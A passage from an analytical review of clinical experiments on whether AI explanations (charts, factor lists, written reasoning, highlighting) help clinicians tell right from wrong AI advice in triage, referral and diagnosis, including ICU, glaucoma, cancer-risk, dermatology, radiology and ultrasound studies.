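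The questionnaire measured whether clinicians would accept the rationales in daily work, and they would. This makes the result more worrying. Clinicians would probably have ignored rationales they hated, but instead they would read a misleading explanation on every referral and object if the service removed it.

The interviews and logs together suggest why over-reliance rose. A clinician who took Mrs Tranter's rationale as a summary had no reason to go back to the letter and find the swollen knuckles. This account is plausible but unproven, since the clinicians who skipped the letter may have been the busiest or most confident ones. The researchers could test it by randomising clinicians again, showing one group the rationale immediately and the other only after they scroll to the end of the letter. If the account is right, the second group should follow fewer wrong recommendations, and will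 probably rate the rationales lower for saving time.

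## Triage and referral experiments read closely

Three lines of published research come closest to that invented rheumatology trial. Hospital doctors in Vienna decided who should get an intensive-care bed, optometrists in an American study decided how soon glaucoma patients should see a specialist, and GPs in a series of English experiments decided whether to refer patients for suspected cancer. None of this research shows that explanations helped clinicians tell right recommendations from wrong ones, and only the glaucoma study could have, because it was the only one that separated right advice from wrong.

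### Intensive-care beds in Vienna

Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues (2023), in *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*, gave 32 physicians the paper records of 59 critically ill patients on ordinary wards. The physicians, 21 residents and 11 staff, all worked in the same department of anaesthesia and intensive care. They had to imagine that the pandemic had caused a shortage of intensive-care beds. For each patient, they estimated the chance of survival with intensive care, saw a computer's estimate, revised their own, and chose between intensive care and palliative care. They had four hours to assess all the patients and typically took three.

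The researchers told the physicians that two independent AI systems would help them, with only one available for each patient. Both displays actually showed the same survival estimates, but one added a chart of the factors that had supposedly influenced the estimate most. The researchers randomised which display each physician saw for each patient, so about half the physicians saw a given patient's estimate with the chart and half saw it without. Few studies of explanations match the advice this strictly between conditions.

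The median weight on advice was 0.35 without the chart and 0.31 with it (P = 0.115). Physicians kept their initial estimate in 30% of cases, and in the rest the median shift was halfway toward the advice.

The typical revision was only four percentage points, but for some patients that could change the decision. In a statistical model of the final decisions, the chance of admission to intensive care was 5% for a patient with an estimated survival of 30%, 50% for one with 51%, and 95% for one with 71%. Raising an estimate from 51% to 55% therefore raises the modeled chance of admission from about 50% to 64%. This assumes that physicians act on a revised estimate as they would on one they reached alone.

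### A chart filled with random numbers

This result is weak evidence that explanations don't change triage decisions, because no group in the trial received a real explanation. The chart mixed real factors with fictional ones, and the researchers generated all its values at random, so it gave physicians no genuine reason for the estimate. The trial was therefore close to a comparison between a placebo explanation and a recommendation alone. Laxar and colleagues present it as a comparison of explaining and non-explaining systems, and their list of limitations doesn't mention the random values.

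As a placebo test, the result is mildly reassuring, because physicians didn't give the advice more weight when it came with a random chart, and they shouldn't have. But two effects may have cancelled out. The appearance of a reason could have drawn physicians towards the advice while the odd details put them off, as the "bogus" explanations did in the Eurovision experiment. Physicians questioned some of the chart's contents in the closing questionnaire, which supports this. The researchers also set negative weights to 0, which would hide any movement away from the advice.

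The researchers planned the trial to detect a difference of 0.2 in weight on advice, so it could have missed a smaller effect. In the blood-order trial, for example, adding a SHAP display raised the weight by about 0.11. The 1,816 usable decisions probably gave more precision than the plan assumed, but the paper reports no confidence interval for the difference.

Carry-over is another possibility, because each physician switched between the two displays throughout the session. A physician who found the chart implausible might have become wary of the plain estimates too, even while believing that a different system produced them. The researchers tested whether seeing the chart with the first patient changed its later effect and found no sign that it did (P = 0.815). This test is weak, because every physician had seen both displays within the next few patients.

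We can't apply the test of usefulness to this trial because Laxar and colleagues did not classify any estimate as right or wrong. Without that classification, we can't compare how often clinicians followed right and wrong estimates. The records came from real patients, so the outcomes of those who went on to intensive care could have provided at least a partial standard for judging the estimates.

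### What the physicians said and remembered

At the end of the session, the physicians rated their trust in the software at a median of 4 out of 10. In February 2023, eight to fourteen months after taking part, they tried to recall how much they had trusted each system. Those who could remember gave the system with the chart 7 and the plain one 4 (P = 0.007). Yet the systems differed only in the chart, which showed random values, and the physicians had given both about the same weight.

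The recalled scores are poor evidence of what physicians felt at the time. Overall trust had risen from 4 to 5.5 by then, so either physicians remembered the systems more favorably or the less trusting ones had forgotten and dropped out of the comparison. Physicians who barely remembered the two systems may also have reasoned that the one that gave explanations must have deserved more trust. Asking about each system on the day physicians used it would have avoided both problems.

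Physicians' ratings of the software's overall influence were more accurate. Those who reported more influence had moved further towards its advice, with a correlation of 0.81. In the experiment on 86 intensive-care doctors, by contrast, ratings of the explanations did not predict prescriptions. The Vienna physicians had an easier question to answer. It concerned the software as a whole, and they had just given two estimates for each of 59 patients, so they had seen whether they changed their minds.

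The correlation doesn't show that physicians could detect the effect of an explanation. A physician might know that the software moved their estimate a third of the way toward its own, but not whether the chart contributed. To find out, researchers would have to ask physicians separately how much each display influenced them. They could then check whether physicians who reported more influence from the chart also gave more weight to the estimates shown with it.

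The qualitative part of this mixed-methods study doesn't fill the gap. Before the session, physicians wrote about how they had learned triage and what criteria they used, such as frailty scores, free beds and clinical experience, but they wrote nothing about the chart. The ratings collected afterwards are a little more informative. Physicians rated the influence of "calculated scores" on their decisions at 3.8 out of 10 and that of the machine-learning model at 5.7, although the supposed machine learning was based on a clinical score for COVID-19 patients.

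### Glaucoma referrals with real explanations

Gomez, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI Enhances Glaucoma Referrals, Yet the Human-AI Team Still Falls Short*, tested genuine explanations on a decision much closer to outpatient triage. Glaucoma can destroy sight before the patient notices anything, so optometrists must judge from test results who needs a specialist soon. Online, 87 optometrists with a median of nine years' experience each read 20 vignettes that included eye pressure, a visual field test and a scan of the nerve fibres at the back of the eye. For each vignette, they chose between referral within three months, referral in three to twelve months, and no referral for now.

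Each optometrist judged five vignettes in each of four conditions. One condition had no AI. The other three showed the recommendation alone, the recommendation with the names of the three factors that had influenced it most, and the recommendation with a points scorecard. The factors came from SHAP, but the display didn't show how much each one had influenced the recommendation. The scorecard was itself the model. It started each patient at 470 points and added or subtracted points for each finding, and a total below 395 meant an urgent referral. In the paper's example, five deductions brought the total to 342.

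Gomez and colleagues chose only patients for whom the scorecard and the deep-learning model behind the other recommendations gave the same answer. In each set of five, four recommendations were right and one was wrong. They judged each recommendation against the patient's later treatment, counting surgery within three months as urgent. This standard has the usual weakness that surgery also depends on the surgeon and the patient.

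| | No AI | Recommendation alone | With top three factors | With scorecard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 51% | 58% | 60% | 62% |
| Agreement with the AI | – | 72% | 78% | 79% |
| Wrong recommendations followed (w) | – | 77% | 92% | 85% |
| Right recommendations followed (r), derived | – | 71% | 75% | 78% |
| Median seconds per case | 35 | 28 | 33 | 33 |

The paper doesn't report how often optometrists followed right recommendations, but its other figures imply the answer. With four right recommendations in every five, agreement is 0.8r + 0.2w, so:

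r = (agreement − 0.2w) / 0.8

For the top three factors, that is (78 − 0.2 × 92) / 0.8, or about 75%.

Accuracy was significantly higher in all three AI conditions than without AI, and did not differ significantly among the three. The explanations look worse when judged by how often optometrists followed the AI than when judged by accuracy alone, where they seem harmless and perhaps slightly helpful. Listing the top factors made optometrists follow the AI more often, by about 4 points when it was right and by 15 points when it was wrong. The list seems to have made them worse at telling right advice from wrong, with d′ falling from about −0.2 to −0.7. The scorecard raised the two rates by about 7 and 8 points, as expected of an explanation that only makes the advice more persuasive.

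The problem did not show up in accuracy because one kind of mistake replaced another. In every 100 decisions with the recommendation alone, optometrists rejected about 23 right recommendations and accepted about 15 wrong ones. With the top factors, they rejected about 20 right ones and accepted about 18 wrong ones, so the total stayed at about 38. The remaining two points of accuracy would have to come from optometrists who rejected a wrong recommendation and then chose another wrong option, though rounding in the published figures could account for much of that.

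Even with AI, the optometrists scored far below the 80% they would have reached by accepting every recommendation. Rejecting correct advice lowered their accuracy more than accepting incorrect advice did when they saw only the recommendation, and at least as much with either explanation. An explanation that reassured them only when the AI was right could therefore have improved their accuracy substantially.

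### How much weight the glaucoma errors can bear

The 15-point rise is statistically significant (P = 0.02), but it depends on very few AI errors. Each optometrist saw one wrong recommendation in each AI condition, so the rates of 77%, 92% and 85% represent 67, 80 and 74 of the 87 optometrists, and the rise is a difference of 13 people. Gomez and colleagues urge caution for this reason.

The study also included only four cases in which the AI was wrong. If an explanation's effect varies between such cases as much as in the earlier sample-size example, having only four leaves a standard error of 10 points, however many optometrists take part. An unlucky choice of four patients could produce a rise of 15 points.

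Even without an explanation, optometrists followed wrong recommendations more often than right ones, most likely because many would have made the same mistakes unaided. Three of the AI's four errors were false alarms, in which it recommended an urgent referral but the patient had no surgery within a year. Optometrists working without AI overstated the urgency of 49% of the cases where overstating was possible. The false alarms therefore often matched what optometrists were already inclined to do, but the study can't show how often because they didn't record a decision before seeing the advice.

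This inclination doesn't explain why the list of factors raised w further, provided that the four wrong cases appeared equally often in each condition. One possible reason is that the factors were true. In the paper's example of an urgent recommendation, the list includes an uneven visual field, thin nerve fibres and a general loss of sensitivity. An optometrist who checks the test results will find all three, and may take that as confirmation. But many patients who don't need surgery soon also have them, and a list of reasons for urgency omits any findings against it.

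Missed urgent patients matter more than false alarms, but the study hardly tested how optometrists respond to them. Its vignettes included nine eyes that had surgery within a year, and the deep-learning model recognised eight. On a separate set of patients, the model recognised only 35% of the eyes that had surgery within three months and 23% of those that had it between three and twelve months. The optometrists therefore saw a tool that looked much better at finding urgent patients than it was. The study doesn't show how they would have responded if the model had missed a series of urgent patients and shown a list of reassuring factors for each.

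The condition without AI always came first, so the rise in accuracy from 51% to 58% combines the effect of the advice with any effect of practice. The researchers randomised the order of the three AI conditions, so practice doesn't bias the comparisons between explanations, though some carry-over between those conditions is likely.

The optometrists' preferences bore little relation to their performance. Most (54%) preferred the scorecard, while 31% preferred the top factors and 13% preferred working without AI. Only two of the 87 preferred the recommendation alone, although the group worked fastest and followed the fewest wrong recommendations in that condition. The optometrists also rated the scorecard as more useful than the recommendation alone (3.34 versus 3.13 out of 5), but their trust in the advice did not differ significantly among the three AI conditions.

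### A cancer risk score for GPs

QCancer is a calculator that estimates the probability that a patient with certain symptoms has an undiagnosed cancer. In an experiment run in 2020 and published in 2022, Kostopoulou and colleagues had 157 GPs read 20 vignettes of patients who might have bowel cancer. The GPs estimated each patient's risk and marked on a five-point scale how likely they were to refer the patient urgently. They then saw QCancer's score, without the calculator's name, and could revise both answers.

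In *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* (Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou, 2022), the GPs' first risk estimates were on average 16.5 percentage points from the score, and their final estimates were 6.4 points from it. The average weight on advice was 0.54, which the researchers describe as one of the highest in the literature. However, the GPs ignored the score in 29% of their responses, adopted it completely in 27%, and ended up near the midpoint in only 12%. The Vienna physicians ignored advice about as often, but when they did move, they moved halfway toward it.

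Referral decisions changed much less. GPs moved to a different point on the referral scale in 26% of responses, but they switched between likely and unlikely to refer in only 3% (95 of 3,140). Of these switches, 47 were away from referral and 48 were towards it. The share of patients whom GPs were likely to refer went from 69% to 68%. A study that measured only the weight on advice would have made the algorithm look very influential, although almost all the patients would have had the same referral decision without it.

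Kostopoulou and colleagues report that the share of appropriate decisions rose from 63% to 68%. A decision was appropriate if the GP was likely to refer a patient with a QCancer score of 3% or more, or unlikely to refer one with a lower score. The 3% threshold comes from national guidance, and the GPs were not reminded of it. The researchers counted uncertain answers as inappropriate, so part of the improvement came from GPs who were uncertain at first and then made up their minds. Without the uncertain answers, the share rose from 75% to 77.5%.

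More importantly, the standard for an appropriate decision was QCancer's score, which was also the advice the GPs received. By that standard, QCancer can't be wrong, and GPs who move towards its score can only become more "appropriate". The experiment therefore can't test whether the score is useful. It was meant only to find out whether GPs would use a risk score at all.

The experiment gave 80 of the GPs something resembling an explanation. Before starting, they read that the algorithm was derived from the records of 2.5 million patients and that it distinguished patients with cancer from those without about 90% of the time. Seventy-two of them said they would trust its estimates. By the end, this group's opinion of the algorithm was about 0.4 points higher than the other GPs' on a seven-point scale. But in the main analysis, the information changed the average revision to GPs' risk estimates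 by only 0.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.2 to +1.9). The average revision was about ten points, so the result rules out a large effect, which few null results in this field are precise enough to do.

That finding also matters for the proposal to compare explanations with a plain statement of the tool's accuracy. Such a statement improved people's performance in the hotel-review experiment but barely affected these GPs, perhaps because they were already giving the score so much weight. Researchers running a trial must therefore measure the statement's effect on the same clinicians rather than assume it will persuade them.

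The GPs may have learned from seeing the score repeatedly, even though it came without reasons. They completed the vignettes in two sessions at least a day apart. Their initial estimates, made before seeing the score, differed from QCancer's by an average of 17.3 points in the first session and 15.7 in the second. Several GPs wrote that they had learned how much particular symptoms matter. The improvement is small, and practice at putting risks into numbers could account for some of it. Still, clinicians may learn a little from a bare score, so researchers testing whether they learn from an explanation should compare it with the score alone.

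### Adding a chart of risk factors

A follow-up by the same group, *Risk prediction algorithms and clinical judgment* (Pálfi, Arora and colleagues, 2024), used a similar method but explained each score by showing the importance of each risk factor. Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, describe this explanation as a chart of the factors' relative weights, taken from the algorithm's coefficients. The chart did not improve GPs' trust in the algorithm or their uptake of its advice. The researchers suggested that GPs may have found it hard to understand.

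Unlike the Vienna chart, this one showed how the model worked, so the experiment tested a real explanation on the clinicians who write referral letters. The result doesn't support the idea that showing GPs risk factors persuades them. The chart may still have been useful, because a useful explanation can leave overall uptake unchanged, as it did in the first worked example.

To answer that question, researchers would have to include some scores that are wrong for a reason the chart could reveal. For instance, they could calculate a score from a patient record that omits rectal bleeding, then mention the bleeding in the vignette. The score would be too low, and a GP could see from the chart that bleeding was not among the factors. If the chart is useful, GPs who see it should move less towards the faulty scores than GPs who don't, but just as far towards the sound ones. This fault is realistic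 because GPs often record symptoms in free text, which a calculator may not read.

Rago and colleagues went on to investigate whether people understand such explanations. Their participants were 94 members of the public and 69 medical students, who read about patients with possible cancer of the stomach or gullet. One was a 65-year-old heavy smoker with indigestion, poor appetite and difficulty swallowing, whose risk QCancer put at 31.9%. Participants saw SHAP values in a chart, and either a chart or a written list from a simpler method called Occlusion-1. This method changes one factor to a healthy baseline, leaves the others alone, and reports how far the risk falls:

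contribution of a factor = risk for this patient − risk with that factor at its baseline

For this patient, the contributions were:

| Factor | Contribution to risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Difficulty swallowing | +30.8 |
| Age 65 (baseline 40) | +28.7 |
| Indigestion | +22.1 |
| Heavy smoking | +17.7 |
| Loss of appetite | +11.3 |
| Body mass index of 30.6 (baseline 25) | −2.2 |

These add up to more than 108 percentage points, although the patient's total risk is only 32%. The arithmetic is correct because the factors in QCancer reinforce each other, so removing any one of the large ones removes most of the risk. Without the difficulty swallowing, the same woman's risk would be about 1%. But a GP who reads the list as shares of a total will misunderstand it. SHAP values avoid this problem, but they are much harder to define in words.

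Most participants could read the ranking. Among the medical students, 86% correctly named the most important factor in at least three of the four explanations they saw. Far fewer knew what the percentages meant. The students' odds of picking the right definition from four options correspond to a success rate of about 39% for Occlusion-1 and 24% for SHAP, compared with 25% for guessing. The public's rates were about 24% and 32%, respectively. Yet the students rated their understanding between 6.2 and 6.8 out of 10, depending on the display.

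This indirectly supports the suggestion that the GPs had struggled with their chart. The participants were students rather than experienced GPs, and they made no referral decisions. The definitions also differed subtly, and Rago and colleagues acknowledge that the question may have been too hard. A clinician may be able to notice that a symptom is missing from the list without knowing exactly what "30.8" means.

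### When the risk estimate changes but the referral does not

A chart of risk factors might also fail to change referrals because a GP's decision depends on more than the risk. In *Determinants of Physicians’ Referrals for Suspected Cancer Given a Risk-Prediction Algorithm* (Kostopoulou, Pálfi and colleagues, 2025), 200 GPs who had not taken part in the first experiment each judged nine patients before and after seeing a QCancer score with no explanation. They described the risk in words, from negligible to high. Their view of the risk changed in 35% of responses and their referral answer in 25%. As in the first experiment, the share of patients they were likely to refer hardly changed, from 65% to 64%.

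After the vignettes, the GPs answered questions about their values. The strongest predictor of referral was how much they thought referral benefits patients. GPs who considered a missed cancer much worse than an unnecessary referral also referred more. Seeing the algorithm's score did not significantly weaken the influence of these values.

The researchers had reason to expect this from two of their earlier studies, one on bowel cancer and one on cancers of the upper digestive tract. Among the 165 GPs who took part in both, those who readily referred patients in one study also did so in the other, so their threshold for acting, in signal-detection terms, was fairly stable. But their discrimination, or skill at telling which patients needed referral, in one study was unrelated to their discrimination in the other.

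An explanation of a risk score can correct a GP's risk estimate without changing the GP's threshold for referral. Suppose a GP puts a patient's risk at 20%, then sees a score of 2% with a clear chart and accepts it. If this GP believes that missing a cancer is the worst possible mistake, they may still refer the patient urgently. In a trial that recorded only referrals, the GP would appear to have ignored the explanation. Recording the risk estimate as well, as the QCancer experiments did, would show that the GP accepted the evidence and referred the patient anyway.

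## When explanations helped and when they misled in diagnosis and treatment

Researchers have tested explanations more widely in diagnosis than in triage. The explanations raised accuracy in some groups, misled others, and sometimes had opposite effects on colleagues doing the same task. Such experiments are still uncommon, though. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* (2026) cites a systematic review of 37 studies of explainable AI for skin-cancer images, only three of which measured how explanations affected people's performance or confidence.

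### Skin images and people without medical training

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports two online experiments with four kinds of AI support. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI.

In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten of them. One group saw only the AI's answer and confidence level. The other groups also saw a heatmap of the areas that had influenced it, similar images with the same label, or a few written reasons from GPT-4V, a language model that can read images. Everyone judged each photograph twice, once with the AI's output and once without. The table shows the change in accuracy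 with AI, in percentage points, and includes the physicians from the second experiment.

| Support | Lay people, AI right | Lay people, AI wrong | Lay people, overall | Physicians, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 | +25.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 | +21.6 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 | +21.0 |
| Written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 | +17.7 |

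When there are only two options, each point of accuracy lost when the AI is wrong means people followed its advice one point more often. Compared with the AI's answer alone, the written reasons therefore made lay people follow right advice about 5 percentage points more often and wrong advice about 6.5 points more often, as a merely persuasive explanation would. Overall accuracy rose by 2.9 points only because the AI was right five times out of six. If people responded the same way to a worse model, the reasons would lower accuracy once the model was right less than about 58% of the time.

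Neither of these increases was significant on its own, but the interaction between written reasons and AI correctness was (P = 0.03). Because the outcome was accuracy, this interaction adds the two increases together and tests whether the reasons were persuasive. It is easy to misread because in the model recommended earlier for triage trials, the outcome is whether clinicians follow the advice, and the interaction tests whether they got better at telling right advice from wrong.

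The soundness of the reasons seemed to matter little. When the AI was right, written reasons that three dermatologists rated as low quality improved lay people's accuracy more than low-rated heatmaps or similar images did. Like the second model in SHIELD, GPT-4V received a diagnostic label and had to justify it. When the label was wrong, it rarely invented signs of disease, but it often cited melanoma criteria that the image met only partly or unclearly. A rationale that cites Mrs Tranter's ibuprofen as a reason for Routine has the same fault, because she does take ibuprofen but that is weak evidence of how long she can wait.

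### Whether physicians resisted wrong advice

The second experiment gave 153 primary care physicians, with an average of six years' experience, a harder task. They looked at 12 photographs without any patient history and typed up to three ranked diagnoses for each. The AI was right about roughly 79% of the images. With its help, the share of correct first diagnoses rose from 11.5% to about 33%. Physicians improved most when the AI gave only its answer, but the 8-point advantage over giving written reasons could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −4 to +21).

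Zewe says in the MIT news article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians caught the AI's errors. The evidence is that wrong advice changed physicians' accuracy by no more than about two points, whichever explanation they saw.

But the physicians' accuracy had little room to fall, since they started at 11.5%, while the lay people started at about 70%. Most cases of over-reliance in this task also leave accuracy unchanged. If a physician first diagnoses a Lyme disease rash as ringworm, then switches to the AI's wrong suggestion of pityriasis rosea, accuracy stays the same because both answers are wrong. A better measure would be how often physicians changed their first diagnosis to match the AI's wrong one.

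The physicians also made limited use of correct advice. Even if all their correct first diagnoses were for images that the AI got right, they ranked its correct answer first for at most about 42% of those images. People who so often don't follow correct advice will also seem resistant to wrong advice. In signal-detection terms, the physicians may have had a high threshold for accepting advice rather than skill at spotting errors.

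Xu and colleagues anticipated part of this objection and gave the same task to 320 medical students. They called participants "deferential" if all their correct answers were on images that the AI also got right. After adjustment for background, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 13.0). It was also about 7 points lower among participants who knew more about skin disease.

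This comparison accounts for the difference in difficulty between the two experiments, but the label depends on skill as well as deference. A physician with 11.5% accuracy who ignored the AI would still have about a three-in-four chance of misdiagnosing every image the AI got wrong, and so of being labelled deferential. Students who recognised fewer skin diseases would get the label even more often. This experiment therefore doesn't establish that experienced physicians are harder to mislead, though they may well be.

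The study's main finding about order also relies on this label. Among physicians who saw written reasons, the share labeled deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the AI's answer came first. The 153 physicians were split across eight conditions, or about 19 per condition, so this is a difference of about four physicians. Final accuracy was nearly the same in both orders.

Specialists who triage referrals in their own field start from much higher accuracy than these physicians, so wrong advice could lower their accuracy by more, and a trial could detect the drop. The experiment came closer to triage when it asked physicians whether they would refer each patient to a dermatologist, order a biopsy, do both or do neither. The main results cover only diagnoses and confidence, but the researchers plan to share their data, and the referral answers would be well worth analysing.

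### Step-by-step reasoning in radiology

The most encouraging result for written explanations comes from specialists. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomised 101 American radiologists with an average of 13.6 years' experience to four groups. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 patients from a short description and at least one CT or MRI image, making 2,020 assessments. One group worked without AI. The other three saw GPT-4's output as a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a comment on each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

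The researchers scored both the diagnosis and the explanation in each output as correct or incorrect. The table shows how often radiologists followed the AI's diagnosis. For the ranked list, the top item counts as the AI's diagnosis.

| | Single diagnosis | Ranked list of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the AI's diagnosis | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over no AI | +5.0 points | +2.5 points | +12.2 points |
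| Followed a right diagnosis, correct explanation | 90% | 88% | 91% |
| Followed a right diagnosis, incorrect explanation | 81% | 75% | 94% |
| Followed a wrong diagnosis, correct explanation | 25% | 63% | No such cases |
| Followed a wrong diagnosis, incorrect explanation | 31% | 80% | 30% |

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a single diagnosis (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct the AI's errors. The override rates support this only when step-by-step reasoning is compared with a ranked list. Radiologists overrode 70% of wrong diagnoses when they saw step-by-step reasoning, and 69% to 75% when they saw a single diagnosis.

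The rates also don't suggest that radiologists were checking the reasoning closely. If they had been, they should have followed the AI less often when its reasoning was faulty. When the AI gave the right diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning, they followed it 94% of the time if the reasoning was faulty and 91% if it was sound. Perhaps they recognised that the diagnosis was right and overlooked the flaws in the reasoning.

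The single-diagnosis group also received some explanation. Its outputs averaged 63 words, and the published example links the scan findings to the diagnosis. The comparison is therefore closer to a short rationale versus a long one (189 words on average).

Better advice accounts for part of the 7.2 points. GPT-4 diagnosed 16 of the 20 patients correctly when it reasoned step by step and 15 when it gave a single diagnosis. Radiologists followed about 90% of correct diagnoses and overrode about 70% of wrong ones, though an override didn't always lead to the right answer. One extra correct diagnosis among 20 would therefore raise their accuracy by 1 to 4.5 points.

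Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this advantage in two ways. First, they ran a regression that adjusted for whether the AI's diagnosis and explanation were correct. The odds of a correct answer were still about 1.7 times as high with step-by-step reasoning as with the single diagnosis. Second, they restricted the analysis to patients for whom the diagnosis and explanation were both correct in all three formats, or both incorrect in all three. For those patients, radiologists scored 78% without AI, 90% with a single diagnosis, 96% with the ranked list and 94% with step-by-step reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning had no significant benefit in this analysis.

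The second check is fairer because it compares the same patients under advice of the same quality, but it leaves out the patients for whom the format changed GPT-4's answer. It also provides little evidence about the effect of wrong advice. Radiologists who saw the ranked list followed most wrong diagnoses, so they could not have scored 96% if many of the patients in this check had come with wrong advice. A trial that attached different explanations to one stored set of recommendations would have prevented the format from changing the advice.

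The ranked list is the clearest warning in this experiment. Its top diagnosis was wrong for seven patients, and for three of them the right diagnosis was further down the list. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so readers stop thinking of other possibilities. Triage clinicians already know all the urgency categories, so a list is less likely to make them overlook one. But they might still favour whichever category the tool puts first, so a service that wants to show arguments for several categories should test whether the ranking itself changes decisions.

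### Explanations that helped some clinicians and not others

In a study by Nicolson and colleagues at Oxford, individual clinicians responded differently to the same kind of explanation. Nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar estimated fetal age from ultrasound images of the head. They judged 65 images without AI help, 65 with a model's estimate, and 65 with the estimate and an explanation, with at least a day between stages. The explanation matched parts of the image to parts of earlier scans that the model treated as similar.

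The average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the model's estimate, then to 14.3 with the explanation. The individual changes at the last step ranged from 7.1 days better to 4.6 days worse. They imply an average improvement of 1.4 days, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 days better to 1.7 days worse. Four of the ten clinicians illustrate the range:

| Change in error | Estimates that agreed with the model | What the clinician said about the explanations |
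|---|---|---|
| −7.1 days | 49% → 98% | Seeing where the model looked improved trust and understanding |
| −7.1 days | 29% → 37% | They showed where to look but were sometimes completely off |
| +0.4 days | 100% → 100% | Proof that the algorithm is accurate would be explanation enough |
| +4.4 days | 97% → 69% | They made the clinician lose interest in the algorithm's view |

The model's average error was only 9.4 days, so almost anything that moved a clinician towards its estimates would reduce the clinician's error. The explanations seem to have persuaded the first clinician in the table and put off the last. They may therefore have helped or harmed clinicians largely by changing how closely they followed the model. The second clinician fits this account less well, because their error fell by a week with little increase in agreement with the model.

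Some of the variation is probably due to chance. Two clinicians agreed with the model on every image in both stages, yet their errors still changed by 1.1 and 0.4 days. Everyone also saw the explanations last, and nobody repeated the stage without them, so practice or fatigue could account for part of any clinician's change.

Nothing the researchers recorded beforehand, including age, experience and opinions of AI, predicted who would benefit from the explanations. With ten people, though, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to be significant, so the study could have missed useful predictors. Clinicians who afterwards rated the explanations as more helpful had improved more (correlation 0.74). Nicolson and colleagues take this to mean that clinicians knew whether the explanations had helped them. Another possibility is that clinicians who liked the explanations followed the model more,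 which nearly always helped in this task. If the model had been poor, those clinicians might have made larger errors.

A triage service can't yet use clinicians' seniority or attitudes to decide who should see explanations. A trial could test whether some clinicians consistently benefit more than others by having each work through two blocks of referrals with explanations and two without, in random order. If the same clinicians benefit both times, the differences between them are real rather than mostly chance.

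### A visible fault that clinicians did not act on

An explanation is most likely to expose a model's error when it points directly to it. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested such a case in a trial, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (*JAMA*, 2023). They asked 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states to judge why patients in vignettes had acute respiratory failure. The possible causes were pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The clinicians had each patient's history, examination, blood results and chest X-ray.

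Each clinician judged two patients without AI, three with a standard model and three with a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. Half the clinicians also saw image-based explanations. For the biased models, the explanations highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

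| | Change from the 73% baseline, no explanation | Change with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Jabbour and colleagues conclude that the explanations did not mitigate the harm. The difference was 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to +7.2), so the explanations could have undone well over half of the harm or added to it. Even at the upper limit, clinicians would have done about four points worse than without AI. The estimates for both the standard and biased models slightly favour the explanations, so there is no sign here that the explanations themselves misled people.

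The most likely reason for the small effect is that clinicians saw the highlighting but didn't know what it implied. To use it, they had to realise that highlighted bone meant the model was probably responding to age, and that this was a reason to discount its diagnosis. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that two-thirds of participants didn't know that AI models could be systematically biased.

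Highlighted words in a referral letter are easier to interpret than a patch of colour on an X-ray, because clinicians know what the words mean. But a rheumatologist who sees "osteoarthritis" shaded and "swollen" unshaded still has to recognise the missing shading as a warning. A trial could test whether clinicians need training to do this by giving half of them a short lesson beforehand, with one example of a model that relied on the wrong words. If highlighting reduces over-reliance only for clinicians who had the lesson, the service needs to train its staff as well as buy the tool.

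### What seems to matter

Expertise probably helps, but less reliably than the dermatology study suggests. Radiologists with well over a decade of experience followed most of the wrong diagnoses at the top of a ranked list, and the optometrists in the glaucoma study followed nearly all the wrong recommendations that came with the top factors. Experts may also gain less from explanations. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 study by Gaube and colleagues in which explanations benefited less experienced clinicians but not experts. Years of service are a crude measure of skill, so researchers running a triage trial should test whether the explanation's effect depends on each clinician's baseline score without AI.

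No explanation format did best across these experiments. Written reasons were the most persuasive for lay people and the least helpful for physicians, while a longer written argument did best among radiologists. The task, the model and the readers all differed, so a triage service can't use these results to rank formats. Explanations seem to make clinicians feel surer. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), they raised dermatologists' confidence in their own diagnoses and their trust in the system. *From algorithm performance to clinical value in AI-assisted skin cancer diagnostics* (2026) describes a reader study in which confidence rose but accuracy was no better than with ordinary AI support. A triage clinician who feels surer may be less likely to ask a colleague about a doubtful referral.

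Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's, but their own accuracy results don't favour either order. Kraft and colleagues had eight sleep specialists mark brief arousals in overnight recordings, with AI help either from the start or only as a check on their finished work. When the AI served as a check, specialists who could see its confidence and the signals behind its output identified arousals about 30% more accurately than those who saw only its output. The specialists worked faster with help from the start, and most preferred it.

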